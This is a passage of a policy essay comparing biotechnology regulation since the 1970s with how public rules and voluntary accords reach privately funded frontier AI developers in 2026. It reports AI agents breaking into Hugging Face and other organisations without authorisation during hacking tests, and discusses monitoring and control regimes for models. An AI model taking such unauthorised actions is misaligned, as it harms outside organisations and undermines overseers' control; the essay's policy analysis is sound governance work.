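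### The bills to make screening compulsory

On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to cover those suppliers. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would apply to anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA to people in the United States, or sells them machines for making it, regardless of who pays for the customer's research.

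The secretary of commerce would have a year to write rules requiring suppliers to screen orders and verify customers. Auditors would check compliance, partly by sending test orders at random intervals. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before it could lose its certification. The attorney general could sue violators, and a judge could order them to stop or award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company.

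The bill also deals with companies' fear of disclosure and the lack of figures on compliance, both of which weakened NIH's voluntary scheme. The Freedom of Information Act would not apply to customer information that suppliers submit about worrying orders, and the secretary would tell Congress every year how many suppliers had passed the checks.

Biologists lobbied hard against the bills of 1977, but DNA suppliers are asking for this one. Senator Cotton's office lists two of them, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, among the bill's supporters. They have a commercial reason to support a law that would make their rivals bear the same costs. Such rules can also favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, where an industry bends regulation to its own advantage,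 among the risks. That risk is a good reason to watch how the secretary writes the rules, but every supplier should still have to carry out the checks.

The heads of the leading AI companies have also asked for a law. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter to legislators published on 3 June, acknowledges that online DNA ordering has sped up vaccine development and helped small teams, but says a malicious buyer could do outsized harm at this point in the supply chain. NSCEB (2026), a congressional commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, according to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress About AI*.

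The letter warns that the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors may "meaningfully erode". If AI makes expertise easier to get, controlling the materials an attacker would still need becomes more important. The argument is sound, but it is also convenient for the people making it, because the law they want would put the work of preventing the threat on DNA suppliers, even though their own technology has contributed to it (Fortune, 2026).

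Congress had not passed a law by mid-November 2026. The Senate had referred S. 3741 to its commerce committee, and the House had its own bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wanted legislators to combine the two and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. California legislators had considered a similar state bill, AB 1864. Gammack credits them for acting but fears a patchwork of state rules, much as NIH officials feared a patchwork of local ordinances in 1977.

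### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Checks on suppliers affect what a laboratory can buy but not which experiments it does. In the early 2010s two research groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. This was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new abilities, and it set off a long argument over whether anyone should do such work.

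The government responded with policies on dual-use research in 2012 and 2014. In 2017 the health department added a framework for reviewing research likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more contagious or more deadly. The framework, whose title began "Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions", applied to federally funded research.

The executive order of May 2025 called for stricter rules, which the government published on 28 July 2026. Wain-Hobson (2026), who campaigns against dangerous gain-of-function research, reports in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the policy prohibits seven categories of it. The ban covers experiments like those on bird flu, the re-creation of the 1918 influenza virus, and the making of "mirror" organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. Officials will review borderline projects case by case. Purely computational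 work is generally allowed unless it produces a biological agent that the policy covers.

It is less clear whether the policy covers privately funded research. Wain-Hobson writes that all principal investigators, research institutions and federal agencies must comply. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote that "the entirety of the biomedical research enterprise" must assess and monitor risks, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Read literally, both descriptions include companies. But neither an executive order nor an executive policy can bind laboratories without federal funding unless a statute authorizes it. The policy probably binds a company only if the company takes federal money or an existing law covers the experiment.

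The Risky Research Review Act, a bill in Congress, would create an independent board to judge high-risk projects, but only those with federal funding.

### Where a private laboratory stands today

According to the National Academies, the NIH Guidelines are still the backbone of American biosafety oversight. In 2013 NIH extended them beyond recombinant DNA to cover synthetic DNA and RNA, but a company that takes no NIH money can still choose whether to follow them. The table compares such a company with a university that has federal grants, as of November 2026.

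| Activity | University with federal life-science grants | Company with no federal money |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work with recombinant or synthetic DNA | NIH Guidelines, if it has NIH support for such work | Voluntary, except in places like Cambridge that have their own law |
| Buying synthetic DNA | Only from certified suppliers, once the 2026 policy is in full effect | From any supplier; many screen anyway |
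| Making a pathogen more dangerous | Prohibited or subject to review under the July 2026 policy | Probably outside that policy |
| Having a pathogen or toxin on the federal list | Restricted by federal law | Restricted by the same law |

The difference matters most for work on dangerous pathogens, where one accident could harm people far from the laboratory, and least for ordinary cloning, which has a long safety record. The law on listed agents covers some of the pathogen work, but a list can't include an organism nobody has thought of yet. S. 3741 would have the White House spend 90 days finding the gaps in federal authority over biological risks and then draw up a plan. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, call this a practical first step, because the country still lacks "clear, accountable oversight for biological risks".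 Unlike the failed notification bill of 1980, S. 3741 wouldn't itself require a private laboratory to tell anyone what it is working on.

Since 1976 officials have extended funding conditions from NIH's grantees to suppliers with no grants. This has probably made a good deal of private research safer, because companies share suppliers, staff and habits with universities. But nobody has found a way to make a funding condition bind a laboratory that pays for everything itself. The rules that do bind such a laboratory are attached to something else it needs, such as a listed pathogen, a building in Cambridge or approval to sell a drug. A law on DNA suppliers would add purchased DNA to that list.

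Funding conditions are also easy to undo. The White House issued the 2024 framework without asking Congress, and a new president ordered its replacement the same way a year later. The 2026 policy is no better protected, and it calls for a review at least every four years.

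## Which public rules reach privately funded AI companies

A frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, needs chips, electricity, staff and customers, but not research grants. American officials therefore can't regulate it through grant conditions, as NIH did with university biologists. Their tools are government contracts, voluntary testing, state disclosure laws and some powers that apply after a company has done harm. The European Commission probably has the strongest legal power over an American company's model.

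### Research grants and capital spending

The White House asked Congress for $2.8 billion for AI research and development in fiscal year 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the capital investments that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make in 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, about 260 times as much. In the third quarter alone they spent over $210 billion, equivalent to the whole federal request about every thirty hours.

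The two figures measure different things, since capital spending buys buildings and chips, many of which run ordinary cloud services, while the federal figure is a request for research money. But even if only one dollar in twenty of the companies' spending went towards frontier models, that share would still be about thirteen times the federal request. The White House has also pledged $5 billion for AI in science, according to Scientific American, but that wouldn't change the comparison much.

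A grant condition would still bind university researchers. The National Science Foundation accounts for $412 million of the 2026 request for programmes devoted mainly to AI, more than any other agency. These researchers study AI and train smaller models, but they can't afford to train the largest ones. Frontier AI developers do that, and no agency can threaten them with the loss of a grant.

### The government as a customer

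The government can also set terms for the AI it buys. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) found 1,743 new federal contracts that mentioned AI between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under them, and the Defense Department accounted for nearly 99 percent of the contracts' potential value. The count depends on the wording of contract descriptions, so it is a rough guide to spending on frontier models.

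A purchasing condition binds a company only if it wants the contract. The usual penalty for refusing is losing the sale, but it can be larger. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the defense secretary labelled the company a supply chain risk. The label bars defense contractors from using Anthropic's technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic sued, and the case was unresolved in June.

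In this dispute the government was punishing a company for keeping restrictions on its model. Purchasing terms could also require more safety testing, but only if the buyer wants it, and nearly all the buying is military. The label didn't stop Anthropic from developing new models. Shortly afterwards the company gave a limited group of organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed officials.

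### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models before release if the developer agrees. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined them by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

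On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a second voluntary scheme, for models that are unusually good at hacking (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Agencies develop classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

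Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the review as testing before public release. If a developer first gives selected partners access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the order sets a deadline earlier than public release.

A developer that refuses faces no penalty. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. According to Tom's Hardware, an early draft would have made the review compulsory, and a later one gave the government 90 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order has no criteria for choosing the trusted partners. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would presumably not qualify for this review.

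The scheme resembles the one NIH set up for companies in 1980. In both, officials review in confidence what a company chooses to submit, and can't punish companies that don't take part. The new scheme is better in one respect, because government testers can use the model itself, whereas the RAC mostly read applications. But NIH published its standards, while the White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 and had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There are good reasons to keep hacking tests secret, but outsiders need to know what happens when a model does badly on one.

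Executive orders are easy to reverse. President Biden's order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting duties on developers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*.

### State laws

States can regulate a company regardless of who funds its work, as the city of Cambridge did in 1977. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, and most of its requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

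Under SB 53, these large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. They must regularly send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, a protection that biotechnology companies' staff lacked in 1980.

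SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. But the company decides what to promise, and the law doesn't require an outside audit. Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, dealt with outside checks. SB 813 proposed letting private bodies chosen by the state certify developers, who would get some protection from lawsuits in return. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Neither bill, as introduced, would have required a developer to get the state's approval for a model.

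New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with duties much like California's. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

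The federal government has meanwhile used a funding condition to put pressure on states that regulate AI. An executive order of December 2025 made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the pressure may still have some effect. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court ruled. A privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

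Local governments have a power closer to the one Cambridge used, because AI companies need buildings. In November 2026, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such measures can block a data center, but they are a poor way to control what a company does with its models, since it can train them elsewhere.

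### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies to American developers that put their models on the European market. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself. If it finds a problem, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales in the EU or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

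Like drug approval, the EU AI Act's rules apply because a company wants to sell something. But unlike a drug company, an AI developer doesn't have to wait for permission, and the European Commission has to find a reason to intervene. A developer that kept a model for its own use and never offered it in Europe could probably avoid most of the Act.

### Consumer protection and lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices by almost any American company. A developer that published false claims about its safety testing would be an obvious target. In earlier cases the FTC has made companies delete algorithms they had built with improperly obtained data, which would be a serious penalty if it were applied to a frontier model. The FTC can also investigate a whole industry and make companies produce documents without first finding that any of them broke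 the law.

People who suffer harm can also sue over negligence or a defective product. As in biotechnology, this deters a company only if the victim can show where the harm came from. A company's records might make that easier for AI than for a bacterium, as long as the model runs on the company's computers. Tracing the harm would be much harder if someone had downloaded the model and removed its safeguards. Courts might use AI developers' published safety frameworks as a standard of reasonable care, as the Office of Technology Assessment expected them to use the NIH Guidelines. Two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own.

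The table shows which public rules apply, as of December 2026, to one model from a large American developer with no government contracts. The model exceeds both the Californian and the European thresholds, and the company plans to sell it in both places.

| Stage | Main rules | Who checks | Can anyone stop it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | SB 53: a published safety framework. EU: notice that the model will pass the threshold | Nobody routinely; California's attorney general can act on a broken promise | No AI law requires permission |
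| Internal use | SB 53: the framework, risk summaries and incident reports | California's emergency office receives the reports; the attorney general enforces the law | No AI law requires permission |
| Public release | SB 53: a report on the model. Federal: voluntary testing. EU: testing, risk reduction and incident reports | California's attorney general; CAISI and the NSA if the developer agrees; the European Commission | No approval needed in either place; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model in the EU |

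Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said in June 2026, "No federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong" (quoted by thezvi in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*). States were still acting without a comprehensive federal law when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covered a debate on the subject in December.

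### The power to halt a model

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to report incidents, assess their models' safety and hire independent auditors. Its most important provision for a privately funded company is the emergency order, which would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model if he found an "imminent catastrophic risk".

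This would close much of the gap in the table, but it is weaker than premarket approval because a developer could carry on unless the secretary acted, while a company can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it. The secretary would also have to learn of the danger in time and show that it was imminent, which is hard for a risk that nobody has seen before.

The bill's future is uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but they will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Crowell & Moring also describe more drastic bills, including one from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development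 until a new federal agency existed to protect the public.

### An FDA for AI

Some proposals go further and would require developers to get permission in advance. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They conclude that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, though better tests and experience with lighter rules could solve some of the problems.

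A regulator would probably test whether a model can break into well-defended computers, act against its developer's instructions without being caught, or help an amateur make a biological weapon. It would also test whether the safeguards hold when someone tries hard to get around them. The review could have several stages, like drug trials. Before a very large training run, the developer would submit its security arrangements and its plan for testing. It would then need permission to use the finished model internally, and separate permission to release it.

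OpenAI asked for part of this on the day of Trump's order, when it called for a law requiring CAISI to test the most powerful models before release, along with independent audits. The Decoder suggests OpenAI may have a business motive as well as a safety one, since large companies can afford such reviews and cheaper Chinese rivals might lose access to the American market. The tests would amount to an approval requirement only if a bad result could block a model's release.

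One difficulty is that nobody agrees on what a developer would have to show about a model. Researchers testing t-PA could count deaths, but regulators can't count the AI disasters that people fear most, because they haven't happened. Carpenter and Ezell emphasise this deep uncertainty about harms. Testing can also miss rare failures. Suppose a model's safeguards fail once in every 10,000 dangerous requests. Testers who try 1,000 such requests have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure, but if users make a million, the safeguards will fail about a hundred times.

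Drug regulators have never had perfect measures either, and the FDA approved t-PA without a large survival trial. An AI regulator could likewise refuse to license a model that gave amateurs working instructions for a weapon, without estimating how many people would die. This approach is reasonable for abilities that testers already know how to measure, but it doesn't help with dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and a licence might make the public too confident that those dangers are absent.

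A more serious problem is that approval at the point of sale would come too late to prevent some harms, just as FDA approval came too late to protect a biotechnology company's neighbours. A drug can hurt few people until a company gives it to them, but a model can do damage while the developer still holds it, because someone may steal it or it may attack outside computers during testing. Reviews before training and internal use would cover more of the danger, but they would be much more intrusive, since officials would be overseeing a company's research. The closest precedent in drug law is the 30-day review before human trials, but the FDA leaves the laboratory work before that largely alone.

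Models also change after release, as developers retrain them and customers connect them to new tools or adapt them for other purposes. Carpenter and Ezell therefore count defining the product among the hardest problems, along with the number of people who share responsibility for the result. Drug law partly solves this by requiring manufacturers to get approval for important changes. The FDA also lets makers of some AI medical devices get a plan for future updates approved in advance, so they don't have to apply each time. Similar rules could work for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but they would not work for one that anybody can download, because the developer can't recall the copies or control what people do to them.

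A regulator that found a serious danger would also be under strong pressure to approve the model anyway. Genentech's share price fell sharply when the FDA's panel declined to recommend t-PA, and AI companies are investing far more before they know how their next models will behave. A required review before the largest training runs would let a regulator object while less money was at stake and give investors a reason to ask about safety before they invested.

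## AI companies' own safety rules compared with the biotechnology firms'

Until a law requires outside review, a frontier AI developer decides for itself whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. The biotechnology companies of 1980 had similar freedom in their laboratories, but they could follow rules that NIH had written, whereas AI companies have mostly written their own.

### Safety frameworks and pauses

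A safety framework works a little like the containment levels in the NIH Guidelines. An AI company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and promises stronger safeguards for models whose abilities reach certain thresholds. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

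In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, since a careful company that stops alone may just let a less careful one overtake it. But leads in AI may not last long. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If gaps between American companies close as quickly, Anthropic will rarely be far enough ahead to pause under the new policy.

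Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some work that summer anyway, after their models had broken into real organisations. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, a large number of OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) calls this the most notable of a recent wave of breaches by AI systems acting on their own. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that it had set up wrongly.

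In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after more incidents, OpenAI paused training again and, according to the Associated Press, said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

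So AI companies will sometimes give up valuable work without a legal order. But OpenAI and Anthropic stopped after the break-ins, and each decided for itself what to stop and when to start again, whereas in 1974 the whole field of molecular biology stopped together before any accident.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the offer. An embedded evaluator could examine a model months before its release, and NIH never had that kind of access to a biotechnology firm. The offer's value depends on whether the evaluators can publish a bad result and whether the company can remove them for doing so.

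### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers of control. First, each company should monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and attempts to enter systems they shouldn't. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board reads both sets of findings and makes sure the problems are fixed.

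The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise it, and doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her firm sells this kind of assessment, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair because each company will hire its own auditors.

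Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that Trump's AI task force later met the companies and set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the minimum standards for those controls are due and the board committees should meet. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before settling what the auditors will check.

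### How this compares with 1980

A biotechnology company could ignore the NIH Guidelines but couldn't rewrite them, whereas an AI company can change its own safety framework when a commitment becomes inconvenient. California does now require large AI developers to follow whatever framework they publish.

Outsiders can see more of an AI company than they could of a biotechnology firm, partly through the government's voluntary testing. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also let METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, study how its agents had behaved, and METR published a report. All this access still depends on the company's consent. The attack also suggests that a developer may not know enough about its own systems, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

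NIH could do nothing to a private company that broke its rules, and an AI company that breaks the accord faces no direct penalty either. But Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and expects the agency to make executives testify and hand over documents.

By 1980, biotechnology companies faced little threat of a federal law. AI companies have had mixed signals from Washington. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but Abiri notes that it never became law. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the government was considering giving the accord legal force. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*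 (2026), the government's new task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October. Some states have already passed binding laws, so even if Congress does nothing, AI companies face more regulation now than most biotechnology firms did.

### Shares and published detail

Some of the professors who advised on recombinant DNA owned shares in companies that NIH's decisions could affect. At an AI company, the people who apply the safety framework are employees, and shares are often a large part of their pay. Holding back a model may cost them money, but their shares also give them a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company.

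The best evidence of a problem concerns departing staff. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. In September 2026 NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned before his equity vested, warning that AI could kill all humans.

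These cases suggest that owning shares can make it expensive to speak freely, but they can't show how shares affect the judgement of the people who stay. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because companies don't have to publish how many shares ordinary employees own. The public also can't comment on a company's internal safety decisions, as it could on the RAC's proposals.

AI companies have also become more secretive about how they make their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out both, along with the hardware and the amount of computing used, citing competition and safety. Developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect changes in the questions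 and in the companies scored.

AI developers publish long reports on their safety tests. A reader learns a lot about how the model did on tests the company chose, but much less about how the company made it. Genentech did roughly the reverse, publishing details of its organisms but much less about its manufacturing. Readers of an AI company's report can at least try the model after its release.

### What earlier writers took from the case

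Grace (2015) wrote *The Asilomar Conference* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of AI. She asked what people preparing for dangerous AI could learn from the biologists. Among other similarities, she found that the risks in both cases were new and hard to assess, and that a mistake might be too damaging to learn from. The main difference was that the biologists worried about experiments they were ready to do, while most people working on AI safety in 2015 were preparing for something they expected at least fifteen years later. The incidents of 2026 have removed much of that difference.

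Grace also concluded that companies had followed the NIH Guidelines more rigorously than most academic organisations, because the companies had strong incentives and more money for safety. She cited an interview with David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, who said that everyone in industry obeyed every RAC recommendation. Baltimore was recalling events from decades earlier, and nobody had inspected enough company laboratories to confirm his claim. His account is weak evidence that AI companies would comply with voluntary rules.

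Her more useful finding is that the scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, whose phone call to Paul Berg had started the discussion, told her that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had affected his own work. A company that judges its own model under its own framework is likely to have the same bias.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He thinks genetic engineering might be a good model for governing AI that is easy to develop but could do great harm. He thinks the pause of the 1970s worked because a fairly small group of researchers agreed about the risk. AI researchers did not agree, and when an open letter called for a pause in 2023,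 even many of its signatories ignored it. He added that a serious incident might change this. The pauses of 2026 partly support this view, since incidents did make companies stop, though not together.

Some of his comparisons don't fit the historical record well. He says that private companies led the development of both genetic engineering and AI, but in 1975 the leading recombinant DNA researchers worked at universities and depended on public grants. He also classes genetic engineering as not dual-use, because he says he is describing policy at the time of Asilomar. People were already worried about weapons then, but they had left that problem to a treaty.

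In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke looked for private groups that had tried to govern a risky technology themselves. He chose six cases, most of them in biology, from twenty leads. People seemed more likely to try when the danger was prominent, the government looked ready to step in and the field was small. Support from respected scientists, and from gatekeepers such as journals or large customers, also helped. He warns that he spent only an hour or two reviewing each effort at first, and that he finds it hard to separate causes.

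Several of Loke's conditions now hold for frontier AI, so it isn't surprising that the companies signed an accord. He also found that governments usually turned the private rules into official ones afterwards. NIH did this after Asilomar, and the health department did it for DNA suppliers, although the department's guidance was weaker than either private standard.

Grotto's *Genetically Modified Organisms* compares AI with engineered crops. Both grew out of American public research money and private investment. Most scientists considered the crops safe, while some commentators feared a catastrophe. The StarLink recall is a useful addition to that comparison, because experts' general confidence in engineered crops did not keep that corn out of people's food.

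Other critics object to who makes the decisions under the Asilomar model. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) discuss an invitation-only AI conference that the non-profit Future of Life Institute held at Asilomar in 2017, which produced 23 voluntary principles. They argue that such meetings exclude the public, strengthen the industry's control and let the people who build a technology define its risks. They also point out that many organisers of the original Asilomar conference attended a follow-up meeting in 2000. Participants there agreed that the model was no longer suitable, partly because commercial interests had undermined the case for letting scientists govern themselves.

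This is a fair criticism of the 1975 meeting, but a less fair one of NIH, which afterwards let the public comment and added non-scientists to the RAC. The criticism applies more strongly to the accord than to the NIH Guidelines, because the accord came out of a White House meeting between the president and company executives.

### Testing the analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, argues that learning why an old policy would not work for AI is itself useful. In biotechnology, voluntary rules may have been good enough for reasons that don't apply to AI.

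The most important difference is that recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than people had feared. Voluntary compliance therefore never had to prevent a disaster, and its record can't show whether it would have. The evidence on AI has moved in the other direction. In 2026 models broke into real organisations, which until then had been mostly a prediction. The break-ins were far less serious than the catastrophes some researchers fear, but this difference strengthens the case for binding rules more than any of the others.

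The comparison doesn't show which rules legislators should write. NIH could keep correcting its Guidelines because they weren't in a statute, and a law on AI would need to let a regulator update the details as the evidence changed.

Biologists could also weaken the organism itself, although according to Grace the strains were hardier than their designers believed. A stolen copy of an AI model is as capable as the original. Grace gives the example of organisms that escape about once a month, where better precautions would halve the chance. The precautions would prevent half the harm if the organisms cause stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would only delay that by about a month. Because software can be copied, there is a stronger case for binding security rules before anyone can steal or release a dangerous model.

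Once copies are public, however, a law can do much less to control their spread. Vermeer describes how the American government restricted exports of strong encryption for about two decades. Determined users got it anyway, and the weaker encryption that companies built for export left security flaws that lasted for years. Governments have a better chance of controlling AI as long as the most capable models need large numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to track than software.

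Having few frontier AI developers makes voluntary agreement easier, which weakens the case for a law, but it also makes a law easier to enforce. In 1980 the government didn't know how many companies were cloning genes, whereas a regulator of frontier AI would have a short list of developers. Voluntary agreement may still be hard to keep. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Loke quotes, wrote in 2004 that a consensus like Asilomar's would be "far harder to achieve today" because the community was larger and competition more intense. Chinese developers haven't signed the accord, and an American law would reach them only if they did business in the United States.

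AI companies can afford to spend far more on safety than Genentech could, but they lose more by stopping. Following the NIH Guidelines cost drug companies fairly little, but an AI company that pauses may leave expensive computers idle and fall behind its competitors. This strengthens the case for binding rules, because each company would lose less by being cautious if its competitors had to follow the same rules.

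The money at stake also makes good rules harder to pass and keep. The encryption controls collapsed partly because they were hurting an important American industry. According to Baker Botts, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson warned of the opposite problem, that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that serve as a "moat" against competition. Both problems are reasons to write the rules carefully, and the second is also a reason not to let the largest companies write them.

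An AI model can do harm before anyone sells it. Most of the binding federal rules on biotechnology applied when a company wanted to test a product in people, release it outdoors or sell it. In a Microsoft Research podcast (2025), Alta Charo, an emerita law professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes the field's approach as regulating applications of a technology rather than the technology itself. This makes sense for a hospital that wants to use AI to diagnose patients. But the models that broke into outside organisations in 2026 did so during their developers' own tests, where rules about applications would not have applied. This strengthens the case for binding rules on training, testing and internal use, rather than relying on approval at the point of sale.
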